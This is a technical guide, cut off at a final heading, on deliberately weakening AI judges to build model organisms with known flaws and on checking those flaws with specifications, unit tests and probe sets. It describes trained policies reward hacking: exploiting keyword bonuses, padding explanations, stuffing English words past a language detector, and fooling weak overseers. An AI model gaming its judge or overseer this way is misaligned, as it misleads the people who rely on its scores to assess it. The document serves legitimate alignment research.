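# How to verify the errors of a deliberately weakened AI judge before training a model on it

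## Why a judge is weakened on purpose and what can go wrong

In language model training, a judge is any program or model that scores another model's outputs and so supplies the reward. It may be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a key, a test suite for a piece of software, or a second language model with written grading instructions. Papers also call it a verifier, evaluator, overseer or reward model. The model that trains on the scores is the policy. Most research on judges' mistakes tries to reduce them, but in a smaller line of work, researchers put a mistake into a judge on purpose, train a policy on its scores, and keep the resulting model as a test case because they think they know what is wrong with it. They may be mistaken, because the weakened judge can behave quite differently from how they intended.

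### How a judge's errors become a policy's habits

Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores works by comparison. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm computes an "advantage" for every answer. In the common method known as Group Relative Policy Optimization, the advantage of answer *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over all the answers to that prompt. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

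Suppose a policy gives four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right. A correct judge returns rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the judge also accepts any answer containing the word "python", and the second answer contains it, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0. The right answer and the accepted wrong one then each get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces them equally. If every answer comes to contain the word, all rewards are the same, all advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing further from that prompt.

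Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, modified a correct checker for sums of decimal numbers to accept any output with a chosen keyword, then trained two small open models on it. With "Certainly" as the keyword, the policy learned to open with that word and mostly kept its arithmetic ability, but it stopped improving before it reached the accuracy of a run with the correct checker. With "python", it learned to write Python-like code and then put an arbitrary number in the answer box. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with the correct checker. The policy in the "python" run only needed to include the keyword to exploit the flaw, but it learned a whole way of answering that tends to come with the word.

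Random errors behave differently because a policy cannot learn to trigger them. When Egashira and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, training slowed, but final performance was mostly near the usual level. Gupta and Joshi find that, overall, the structure of errors matters more than their rate, though they add some qualifications. For instance, random errors can lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

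Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's score from the judge rises while its true quality stagnates or falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires true quality to fall. In one of its cases, the policy produced hacks from the start, yet acceptance and correctness both kept rising, so hacks alone do not amount to reward hacking.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The policy has to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered in each. One of their weakened judges checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize unnecessary ones. The policy learned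 to add unnecessary features, and late in training one explanation cited eight when only three determined the decision. The judge's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Exploitation is much harder to detect without an exact standard of that kind. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that real improvement and exploitation of the judge's errors both increase as the judge's score rises. It uses a panel of stronger judges to separate the two, but does not treat that panel as ground truth.

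The same thing happens unintentionally in commercial training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Once GPT-5.1 was out, ChatGPT mentioned goblins nearly three times as often as before (an increase of 175%), but the company found the cause only several months later. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality scored outputs with creature words above outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Responses using that personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". During training, the habit also grew in samples that did not use the personality, by nearly the same proportion as in samples that did.

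### Why researchers want a model with a known failure

An alignment measurement is a method for finding out whether a model has some harmful habit or hidden aim. Testing such a method requires models for which the right answer is already known. Ordinary models are poorly suited to this because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes, the ground truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. The goblins, for example, took months to explain even though they were easy to spot.

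Researchers therefore make model organisms, which are models given a deliberately chosen fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*, covering 14 hidden behaviours that range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questions each model and submits ten guesses about what is wrong with it. A classifier counts the attempt as a success if any guess matches the implanted behaviour. Every comparison between auditing tools relies on the list of implanted behaviours as its answer key.

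The AuditBench models learned their behaviours through direct fine-tuning on conversations that display them or documents that describe them. This may be too artificial. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere et al.) tests the suspicion that such training makes the behaviours unrealistically easy to find for methods that inspect a model's internals. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also calls for more natural model organisms. Training on a weakened judge is one way to get closer to how the goblins arose, because the policy discovers the bad behaviour through the judge's rewards without being shown it.

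Weakening a judge gives a researcher less control over the trained behaviour than fine-tuning on transcripts that demonstrate it. The weakened judge only creates an incentive, and the policy may or may not respond to it. Researchers also disagree about how reinforcement learning leads to hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view in the literature that it only carries over hacking the base model already did, and another that it amplifies small initial amounts of hacking.

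The idea of having a poor overseer supervise while a better one checks is older and is called sandwiching. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits it to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, with a forerunner in 2019 work by Irving and Askell. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states the problem that motivated it as a working assumption that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is hard and gets harder as the gap widens. Sandwiching imitates that situation with people who exist today. In the version described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), non-experts use the oversight technique being tested to try to get reliable work out of a model on a task they cannot judge well. Experts take no part until the end, when they review the resulting model and compare it with one aligned under their own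 careful supervision. The difference shows how much the technique made up for the non-experts' lack of knowledge.

Later work replaced the human non-expert with a weaker model or a program, which made the experiments easier to repeat. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and noted the resemblance to sandwiching. Other researchers wrote the weak overseer as a short program, such as the simulated overseers for the word game CodeNames.

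A deliberately weakened judge belongs to this family, though its purpose is nearly the opposite. In sandwiching, the experimenter hopes a technique will overcome the overseer's existing weakness, whereas here the experimenter chooses the weakness and wants the policy to learn it. This also requires knowing more about the weakness. Sandwiching only requires that the non-expert be worse than the expert, but for an answer key, someone has to know how the judge is worse and by how much.

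### Six ways to weaken a judge

The methods in use differ mainly in how much a reader of the code can tell about the flaw before running anything.

| Method | Can one read the flaw off the code? | What remains to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a rule, such as dropping a condition or loosening a tolerance | Yes | How many inputs the edit affects |
| Adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as a keyword | Yes, if the judge is a program | How often outputs have the feature, and how good those outputs are |
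| Hiding part of the input, such as the reasoning behind an answer | Only the omission | How the judge scores without it; a language model may guess the missing part |
| Adding random noise | Yes, both rate and direction | How often the noise reverses the ranking of two outputs |
| Changing the prompt of a language-model judge | No | The flaw itself and everything around it |
| Fine-tuning a judge on corrupted labels | No, only the corruption of the labels | The flaw itself and everything around it |

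Even in the favourable rows, the code doesn't show how many decisions an edit changes. Among the seven weakened judges that Arunkumar and colleagues built, some worked from an out-of-date access policy with one rule missing. Deleting one rule changed the decision on 10.11% of all possible requests, while deleting another changed 2.29%. The two deletions look equally harmful when read, and only a count over the inputs shows that one changes more than four times as many decisions as the other.

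One judge had a hidden input, so it looked at the final decision and ignored the reasons for it. It preferred the worse of two explanations with probability 0.504, about the same as a coin flip. This follows fairly directly from the design, since good and bad explanations usually came with the same correct decision. Another judge had random noise added, so it misread each feature as cited or uncited with a fixed probability. It picked the worse explanation with probability 0.043 when the misreading rate was 5%, and with probability 0.308 when the rate was 30%.

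A readable rule can also depend on a component that nobody has read closely. Egashira and colleagues wrote a judge that used an off-the-shelf language detector to reject every answer in English, intending the policy to learn to answer in another language. One of their two models did switch to Chinese. The other learned to stuff its answers with repetitive English words, which the detector did not classify as English. This flaw in the detector was not obvious from the judge's code.

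A language-model judge has no explicit rule to read. If its prompt tells it to overlook missing citations, the effect on the scores depends on how the model responds to that instruction. The instruction may do nothing, or it may also make the judge lenient about invented citations. Weakening a judge can also have little effect on training. For one of their seven judges, Arunkumar and colleagues replaced the exact step that identifies the cited features with a language model. They counted this judge as degraded, but a policy trained on it did about as well as one trained on the exact judge, because the language model's errors left the ranking of the explanations intact.

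### Two claims that need evidence

A researcher who enters a flaw in an answer key relies on two claims. The first is that the weakened judge errs in the intended direction and to the intended degree on the inputs the researcher meant to affect. The second is that on all other inputs it errs as often as the unmodified judge did, and in the same directions.

The second claim is about a change in the judge's errors because the unmodified judge already makes some. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model judge wrongly accepted 33.6% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of good ones on a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no bad answers but rejected 10.4% of good ones. Weakening such a judge adds errors to the ones it already makes, and the policy trains on both.

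If the second claim fails, an auditor can be marked down for reporting a real fault. Something close to this happened with AuditBench. After training their first set of models, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of their investigator at work and found a fault that nobody had planted. Some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's next message. The cause was a bug in the datasets for one of the training methods, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. In the worst-affected model, the fault appeared in 66.3% of responses on a targeted test. An investigator that reported only this fault would have failed, since only the planted behaviour counted in the grading. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran its experiments. The rate on that test was then 0.6%, and the few remaining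 cases were false alarms. The bug was in fine-tuning data and not in a judge, but a side effect in a judge would also make the answer key wrong, and would be harder to trace to a line in a file.

Undocumented damage can distort results even when no auditor mentions it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that showed the same planted behaviour at about the same rate, 71%. One chatted normally, while the other had begun to repeat itself on everyday questions. A tool that reads intermediate predictions from a model's inner layers found words related to the planted behaviour more often in the model that chatted normally. Across 19 such models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test. This is a correlation from a small sample, but a researcher who looked only at the rate of the planted behaviour would have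 attributed the difference between the two models' results to the tool.

If the first claim fails, the auditor has to find something that does not exist. Suppose a research team makes its judge accept wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, but the modification works only half the time. Gupta and Joshi cite such a trigger, which the policy never exploited. Egashira and colleagues found that phrases that were rare at the start and tended to come with worse answers became even rarer during training and did not affect the policy. The flaw would then be in the judge's code but not in the model. An auditor who examined the model carefully and reported nothing would be correct, but the report would be marked as a miss against the answer key.

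Even a few models that never learned their intended flaw can reward guessing, as well as adding noise. If there are two in a set of ten, an auditor who reports only flaws that are present can score at most eight. An auditor who guesses from a list of typical flaws can score higher, and loses very little by guessing wrong when allowed ten guesses per model, as in AuditBench.

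## Stating the intended flaw so that it can be tested

Researchers can't check either claim until they have written down what the judge is supposed to get wrong. They need a specification precise enough that two people would predict the same numbers from it. "The judge is too trusting" is too vague, because almost any measurement would fit it. They also need to write the specification before the first measurement, because otherwise they could describe whatever errors they found as the ones they wanted.

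In an invented example that later sections continue, a team has a language model that judges answers to maths problems. It accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The team wants a judge that is misled by reassurance. It should accept 80% of wrong answers that include a claim to have been checked, but still accept 5% of other wrong answers and 95% of right ones, each within 3 percentage points.

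| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| What the judge reads | The problem and the full text of the answer |
| Inputs the flaw covers | Wrong answers with a statement that the result has been checked |
| Direction | Accepting wrong answers |
| Size | Acceptance rises from 5% to 80% |
| Fixed or random | Fixed: the same text always gets the same verdict |
| What must not change | 5% acceptance of other wrong answers, and 95% of right answers with or without the claim |
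| Tolerance | 3 percentage points on every rate |

### Scope, direction and size

The phrase "claim to have been checked" needs a definition. In the example, "I verified this by substitution" counts and "I am confident in this result" does not. An answer that includes a faulty check also counts, since it still presents the result as checked. "Wrong" refers only to the final result, so a correct number reached by bad reasoning is a right answer. These choices matter because each one moves some answers from a group with a target acceptance rate of 80% to one with a target of 5%.

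The first line of the table is easy to forget. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, pass their judges only the contents of the last answer box, or the last 1,000 characters if the policy did not use a box. If a policy wrote "I have checked this" above the box, the judge would never see it, so a flaw that rewarded the sentence there could not affect training.

Direction is simple for a judge that only accepts or rejects: it can accept bad outputs or reject good ones. With graded scores it is harder. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulates judges that are too harsh, too generous, reluctant to give extreme scores, or shifted up or down throughout. All five distortions keep the outputs in the same order. A constant shift has no effect on the kind of training described earlier, because adding *c* to every reward also adds *c*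 to the mean:

((r_i + c) − (mean(r) + c)) / std(r) = A_i

So a judge can have a large signed gap and still train the same policy as a correct judge. The other distortions also preserve the order, but they can change what the policy learns. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 1, 5 and 6. The mean is 4, so training encourages the middle answer, which is above the mean. If a harsh judge gives 1, 2 and 6, the order is the same, but the mean is 3 and training discourages the middle answer. A team that weakens a judge that gives graded scores should therefore state how the flaw affects both the scores and the ranking.

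The flaw's size has to be stated as a rate for each group of inputs, because the overall error rate depends on what the policy writes. If 2% of the policy's wrong answers include a claim to have been checked, the judge in the example accepts 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5% of all wrong answers. If the policy learns to include the claim in 60% of its wrong answers, the same judge accepts 50% of all wrong answers.

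An experiment by Egashira and colleagues is a good reason not to specify a flaw by its overall rate. They wrote a judge for sums that accepted any answer within a certain relative distance of the correct one, above or below. They then halved the interval, so that the judge accepted errors on one side only. The second judge accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a lower false acceptance rate at the start of training, but it did more damage, especially to one of their two models. They suggest that a one-sided interval systematically pushes the policy towards overestimates or underestimates. "Accepts answers that are off by up to 10%" would describe both judges, so the specification has to say whether the judge accepts overestimates, underestimates or both.

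### Fixed or random, and how much may change

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, so its rate stays constant throughout training. An error that depends on anything else in the problem or the output is systematic, and its rate can change.

The flaw in the example is systematic because it depends on a claim in the text, but the 80% is still ambiguous. The claim might mislead the judge at random, with an 80% chance each time it appears. It might always mislead the judge on 80% of problems and never on the rest. Or 80% of the possible wordings of the claim might mislead the judge. All three would give roughly the same rate on a set of test answers.

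They would train different policies, though. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem, all wrong and all claiming to have been checked. With the coin, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is 0.8⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 17%. In the other 83% of cases, training would encourage some answers and discourage others by chance. If the verdict depends on the problem, all eight answers get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. If it depends on the wording, the policy gets a consistent signal about which wording works and can push the acceptance rate well above 80%. The team in the example runs its judge without random sampling, so the same text always gets the same verdict. This rules out the coin, but the verdict could still depend on either the problem or the wording, so the team should test each problem with several wordings of the claim.

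The 3-point tolerance is a judgement about how much unintended change the model variant can bear before the answer key misleads people; it isn't derived mathematically. Fixing it early is still worthwhile, because a miss is hard to explain away once the limit is written down. Arunkumar and colleagues set a similar limit for the results of training. They predicted that certain weakened judges would lower the policy's true score by no more than 0.05. In one run the score fell by 0.065, and they reported this as a failed prediction instead of averaging it with a better run.

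An average within the tolerance can hide a second flaw. Suppose 4% of the other wrong answers cite a textbook, and the weakened judge accepts 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The average is 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 5% = 8%, exactly the limit. The judge still meets the specification, despite having an unplanned flaw as severe as the intended one. The team should therefore list the kinds of wrong answer that the change is most likely to affect by accident, and require 5% acceptance, within the tolerance, for each kind separately. In the example, these could be answers that express confidence, answers that cite an authority, and unusually long answers.

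### Four overseers for a word game

Many researchers specify a flaw by describing what they did to the judge. The CodeNames experiments in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) are a good test of whether such a description is enough, because the overseers are short Python functions and the true score can be computed.

The simplified game has six good words and four bad ones. The policy gives a one-word clue. A fixed embedding model, which scores how similar two words are in meaning, then guesses words from most to least similar to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses. The overseer has to work out this score from the clue by finding the bad word most similar to the clue and counting the good words that are more similar. The robust overseer does this correctly for all ten words, and each of the other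 three has one flaw.

Suppose the good words have similarities to the clue of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bad words 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The closest bad word is at 0.6 and three good words are closer to the clue, so the true score is 3. The lazy overseer skips two good words. If it skips the ones at 0.9 and 0.5, it counts 2. The negligent overseer skips two bad words. If it skips the ones at 0.6 and 0.1, the closest bad word it sees is at 0.4, and it counts 4. The biased overseer looks at every word but halves the similarity of two bad words. If it halves the same two, the word at 0.6 drops to 0.3, the closest bad word appears to be at 0.4, and it also counts 4.

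The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each overseer and tested the resulting models on 4,096 random games. The signed gap below is the overseer's score minus the true score.

| Overseer | Flaw in the code | True score | Overseer's score | Signed gap | Games scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | None | 3.29 | 3.29 | 0 | 100% |
| Lazy | Skips 2 of 6 good words | 3.06 | 2.40 | −0.66 | 49% |
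| Negligent | Skips 2 of 4 bad words | 2.78 | 4.22 | +1.44 | 43% |
| Biased | Halves the similarity of 2 of 4 bad words | 2.69 | 4.26 | +1.57 | 41% |

The negligent overseer ignores words and the biased overseer misjudges them, but their results are nearly the same. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* attributes this to the strength of the bias, since halving the similarity almost always pushed the affected bad words below the good ones, which is much the same as ignoring them. With a factor of 0.9, the bad word at 0.6 in the invented game would drop only to 0.54, and the overseer would get the right score. "Underweights two bad words" describes the biased overseer with either factor. Similarly, the lazy and negligent overseers both "skip two words", but one is pessimistic and the other is optimistic. A description of the mechanism does not determine the error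 profile, so the specification has to state the errors themselves.

The small difference between the negligent and biased rows probably means little, since each row is a single training run. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple search over random clues, the order reversed, with true scores of 2.16 for the negligent overseer and 2.24 for the biased one. When they trained policies with an extra reward for fooling the overseer, the true scores fell to 1.73 and 1.46, respectively. The two flaws therefore differed somewhat more in their effect, though again with one run each.

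The mechanism does matter once the set-up changes. In one variant, a second model criticises each clue by naming a bad word that it expects the guesser to pick too early, and the overseer only decides whether the criticism is right. The negligent overseer's habit of skipping bad words then does no harm, because the critic points to them. Training on this overseer was the same as training on the robust one, with a true score of 2.95. The biased overseer still misjudged the words it was shown, and the policy trained on it reached only 2.60. A team that plans to reuse its weakened judge in another set-up should record both the mechanism and the errors, and measure the errors again in the new set-up.

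The gaps in the table were also measured on clues written by trained policies. Training on the negligent overseer rewards a policy for clues that this overseer overrates, so the gap may well be smaller on an untrained model's clues. A target such as 80% therefore needs to specify which model's outputs it applies to. In the example, the team means answers from the policy before training.

### Unit tests for flaws written as code

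When the flaw is implemented in code, a team can verify part of the specification with unit tests before collecting any test answers. A unit test is a small program that runs another program on chosen inputs and compares the output with what it should be. The most useful unit tests here check an invariant, an equality that must hold for every input if the weakening does only what it is meant to do.

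Arunkumar and colleagues built their weakened judges so that each one corrupts a single stage of the exact judge, and they tested them against invariants of this kind:

- The judge with random noise must give the same rewards as the exact judge at a misreading rate of zero, and must misread every feature at a rate of one.
- Another judge cannot tell apart features in the same group, so an explanation can get credit for citing the wrong member. If every group has a single member, it must equal the exact judge.
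- The judges with an out-of-date access policy must equal the exact judge on every request where the missing rule affects neither the decision nor the reasons for it.

The two ends of the first test catch different mistakes. If a programmer accidentally dropped the penalty for overlong explanations while adding the noise, the test at zero would fail. Only the test at one would reveal a noise function that did nothing. The third test needs its condition on reasons because, when two rules both block a request, deleting one leaves the decision unchanged but can change which features explain it. A test that checked only decisions would wrongly require the rewards on that request to stay the same.

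Two runs of the same noisy judge can differ even when the code has no fault, which makes such comparisons harder. Arunkumar and colleagues solve this by seeding the noise, so the random numbers are the same every time. The CodeNames researchers used seeding to compare whole training runs. In one variant, the policy lists the words its clue is aimed at, so the overseer no longer has to search through the good words and laziness should make no difference. The researchers confirmed equivalences like this one by starting the supposedly redundant runs and stopping them once the first few steps had matched exactly.

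Some code also guarantees the direction of a flaw. The lazy overseer counts only a subset of the good words, so it can never score a clue too high. The negligent overseer can never score one too low, because it compares the good words with only a subset of the bad ones. The guarantee for the biased overseer is conditional, because halving a similarity lowers it only if it is positive. A test on random games would find any exceptions within minutes.

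Passing these tests shows that the code does what its author designed it to do, which may not be what the specification requires. Suppose the team in the maths example wrote its flaw as a program around the unmodified judge. When the judge rejects an answer that claims to have been checked, the program overturns the rejection at a set rate. To raise acceptance from 5% to 80%, it has to overturn 0.75 / 0.95, or about 79%, of these rejections. The program passes all of the tests because it matches the unmodified judge when the rate is zero, accepts every answer with the claim when the rate is one, and never changes the verdict on an answer without the claim.

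But the program overturns rejections without checking whether the answer is wrong. The unmodified judge also rejects 5% of right answers, and the program overturns 79% of those rejections when the answer makes the claim. Acceptance of right answers with the claim rises from 95% to 98.9%, which is outside the tolerance. This increase also gives the policy an extra incentive to make the claim when its answer is right. The team could fix this by giving the program an answer key, so that it overturns rejections only for wrong answers. The team would probably have missed the problem if the specification had no line for right answers that make the claim.

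### Why prompts and fine-tuning allow no such proof

Even the repaired program has to recognise a claim of checking, which people can word in many ways. A list of phrases will miss some of them, and a language model used as the detector will also make errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add a fixed bonus to a judge's score when a second language model detects a feature such as self-praise. The size of the flaw is therefore exact, but its scope depends on the detector.

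If the team puts the flaw into the judge's instructions, for example by adding "Trust answers whose author has checked the result," it can't determine the flaw's effects exactly and can only estimate error rates from samples. There is no noise level to set to zero. Deleting the sentence restores the unmodified judge, but that would be true of any added sentence, so it doesn't show what this one does. The team also can't isolate the part of the judge that the sentence affects, because a language model processes the whole prompt together and the new sentence can influence how it reads everything else. And because the inputs are free text, the team can't test them all.

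The judge may not follow the instruction meant to weaken it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 1,000 medical conversations, each with a response and a grading criterion, reversed the meaning of the criterion, and asked the same judge again. A judge that followed the criterion would have flipped its verdict each time, but this one did so in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. These figures probably overstate the problem for a team working today, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, which the researchers then checked by hand. Some of the failure also comes from the judge being poor at grading in general. When the criterion stayed the same and the response changed from meeting it to violating it, the judge changed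 its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs. Still, a team whose answer key assumed that the judge would apply the reversed criterion would have been wrong about most verdicts.

An edit can also change things it was meant to leave alone. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) cites a finding that rewording grading instructions can shift a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%, even when the criterion stays the same and the new wording passes the usual validation. The sentence about trusting checked answers might therefore change whether the judge accepts other wrong answers, merely because the prompt is different.

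Fine-tuning leaves even less to inspect, because it changes the judge's weights and no line of text corresponds to the flaw. Lyu and colleagues compared a small open model used as a judge with a version that others had fine-tuned to check maths answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of 471 problems, compared with 13% for the original. It accepted the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them on 61%, compared with 37% for the original. The accuracy scores did not reveal these errors, and the researchers found them only by submitting the empty answers to both judges.

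## Building a held-out probe set with trustworthy labels

To measure the rates in the specification, the team needs probes, which are test inputs with known labels. In the maths example, each probe is a problem and an answer to it, labelled for whether the final result is right and whether the answer claims to have been checked. The team runs the judge on all the probes and compares its acceptance rates with the targets. This comparison can mislead if the team used the same probes to build the weakened judge, or if the labels are wrong.

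### What the probes must be held out from

Testing the weakened judge on inputs that influenced it will tend to make it look closer to the specification than it is. These inputs include a fine-tuned judge's training examples and, for a prompted judge, the examples in its instructions and the answers the team used to compare drafts of those instructions. They also include any answers the team used to set a cutoff score. If the team sets the cutoff so that 80% of 200 wrong answers with the claim pass, the pass rate on those 200 answers will be 80% however the judge behaves on others.

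Comparing drafts is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the team tries 20 drafts, each on a fresh batch of 100 wrong answers with the claim, and every draft has a true acceptance rate of 70%. Chance typically moves each measurement by 4 or 5 points, so the best of the 20 will show about 79% on average. The team would pick that draft and think it had nearly reached its target, but on new answers the rate would fall back to about 70%.

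A random split of the probes fixes this, but the held-out half still resembles the half the team worked with, so the team should also hold out some wordings of the claim. If it developed the judge with "I verified this by substitution", some held-out probes could use "putting the value back in gives the same total". This tests whether the judge responds to claims of checking in general or only to certain phrases, which matters because the policy will produce its own wordings.

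Holding out topics tests whether the flaw carries over to other subjects. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained a reward model on conversations in which a stock opening phrase usually marked the better answer. They then added the phrase to answers in several test sets. The model's accuracy was 12.0 points lower than that of a reward model trained and tested without the phrase on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, but only 0.2 points lower on TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. This may be partly because accuracy on TruthfulQA had little room to fall, since the model trained without the phrase scored only 58.5% and guessing gives 50%. A team that tested only on TruthfulQA would have concluded that the phrase hardly mattered.

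Including answers from several models in the probe set shows whether the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a small judge, Qwen3-4B, that marked school maths problems without seeing the correct result. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B itself had written, but only 35% of those by Gemma-3-12B. The two models probably fail on different problems, so writing style may not fully explain the gap. Even so, a team that took its probes from one of these models and used the other as its policy could have misjudged the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers by 30 percentage points.

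### Five kinds of probe

| Kind of probe | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of an answer that differ in one feature | Whether the feature changes the verdict | How often the policy will produce the feature |
| An existing answer with a fixed phrase inserted | The effect of that phrase | The effect of other wordings |
| A text generated by a program | Error rates for rare combinations, with exact labels | Whether the judge treats ordinary answers the same way |
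| A natural output of the policy | The error rates at the start of training | Which feature caused a verdict |
| A solution with an annotated error | Whether the judge catches a realistic mistake, and for the right reason | The effect of the trigger, unless the team adds it |

Generated probes are the easiest to label. The CodeNames games described earlier were generated, as was the grid of probes on which Arunkumar and colleagues measured their weakened judges. For the maths example, a program could fill a template with numbers, work out the result, corrupt one step of the solution, and add the claim or leave it out. It could produce 500 long wrong answers that make the claim but express no confidence, even if the policy would write such an answer only once in ten thousand attempts. But template text is stiff and repetitive, and a judge that accepts a fluent answer because of the claim may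 not accept a stilted one.

Natural outputs include wordings nobody on the team would have thought of, but many samples are needed to find a rare feature. If 2% of the policy's wrong answers make the claim, the team needs 10,000 wrong answers to find 200 examples. Somebody also has to decide which answers make the claim, whereas the team already knows this when it inserts the phrase itself. And if the policy tends to make the claim in longer answers, a higher acceptance rate could be due to the length.

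*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for research on overseeing AI models. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and one also covers law and surgery. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with the errors they found. The errors in the medical questions are mistakes that language models actually made. Experts wrote the flawed solutions for a set of graduate-level science questions, and a language model wrote those for a set of theorem-based problems.

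With these annotations, you can test whether a judge rejects a solution for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues asked eight models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, how. On the science questions, GPT-4o detected errors about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at saying what they were. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model found the fault in 40% of them and human experts in 26%. These models are one to two years old, so current ones may do better.

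The team in the maths example can ignore this distinction because it defines "wrong" only by the final result. A team that wants a judge to overlook missing citations can't ignore it, because the judge might reject answers that lack citations for some other reason and so appear not to have the flaw. Recchia and colleagues also warn that deliberately introduced errors may differ from the ones a deceptive model would make, so rates measured on them may not apply to a trained policy.

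### Changing one feature and nothing else

A pair of answers that differ in one feature gives the most direct evidence of what causes a verdict, provided they differ in nothing else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then rewrote each answer with more of that feature.

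GPT-4o then edited the rewrite again to take the feature out, and the researchers compared the two edited versions. They did not use the original for the comparison because rewriting leaves other traces, such as smoother phrasing. Since GPT-4o had edited both versions, most of these unwanted changes should cancel out. Reber and colleagues introduced this method in earlier work and named it RATE. In the maths example, a model would add a claim of checking to an answer and then remove it, and the judge would see both edited versions.

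The researchers then needed to know which version was better, since a judge may be right to prefer a longer answer. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. They compared the majority judgements with the choices of four reward models and of three commercial language models acting as judges.

The human labels were needed to tell which of the reward models' preferences were biases. People preferred the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 47.5%, a rate that would look like indifference without the human labels. The reward models chose the version with list formatting about as often as people did, although their rate of 89.5% would look like a severe bias on its own. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. The commercial models preferred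 the more flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement between raters of 71.9% for length and 85.7% for vagueness, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The lowest possible score is therefore 67%, and three people tossing coins between two answers would average 75%. The comparison is rough because raters could also vote for a tie, but it suggests that many individual labels for length are close to arbitrary. A team can trust these labels more for an overall rate than for the verdict on a particular probe. A majority preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, which would be very unlikely if people had no preference about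 length.

The main fault to look for in these pairs is a rewrite that changes more than the chosen feature. For the length pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But in their printed example, the original is one sentence on the benefits of exercise, while the longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A judge that prefers the longer version may be rewarding the extra information. In their appendix, the prompt for removing list formatting is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This may be a printing mistake, but readers can't tell which prompt produced the pairs.

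A program can easily catch some of these faults. In the maths example, it can confirm that both versions have the same final result and nearly the same length. To catch the rest, the team can take a sample of pairs and ask someone who does not know the purpose of the rewrite to list the differences between the two versions in each pair. If the lists often include anything besides the claim, the pairs are unsuitable.

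### Adding a phrase to bad answers or to all answers

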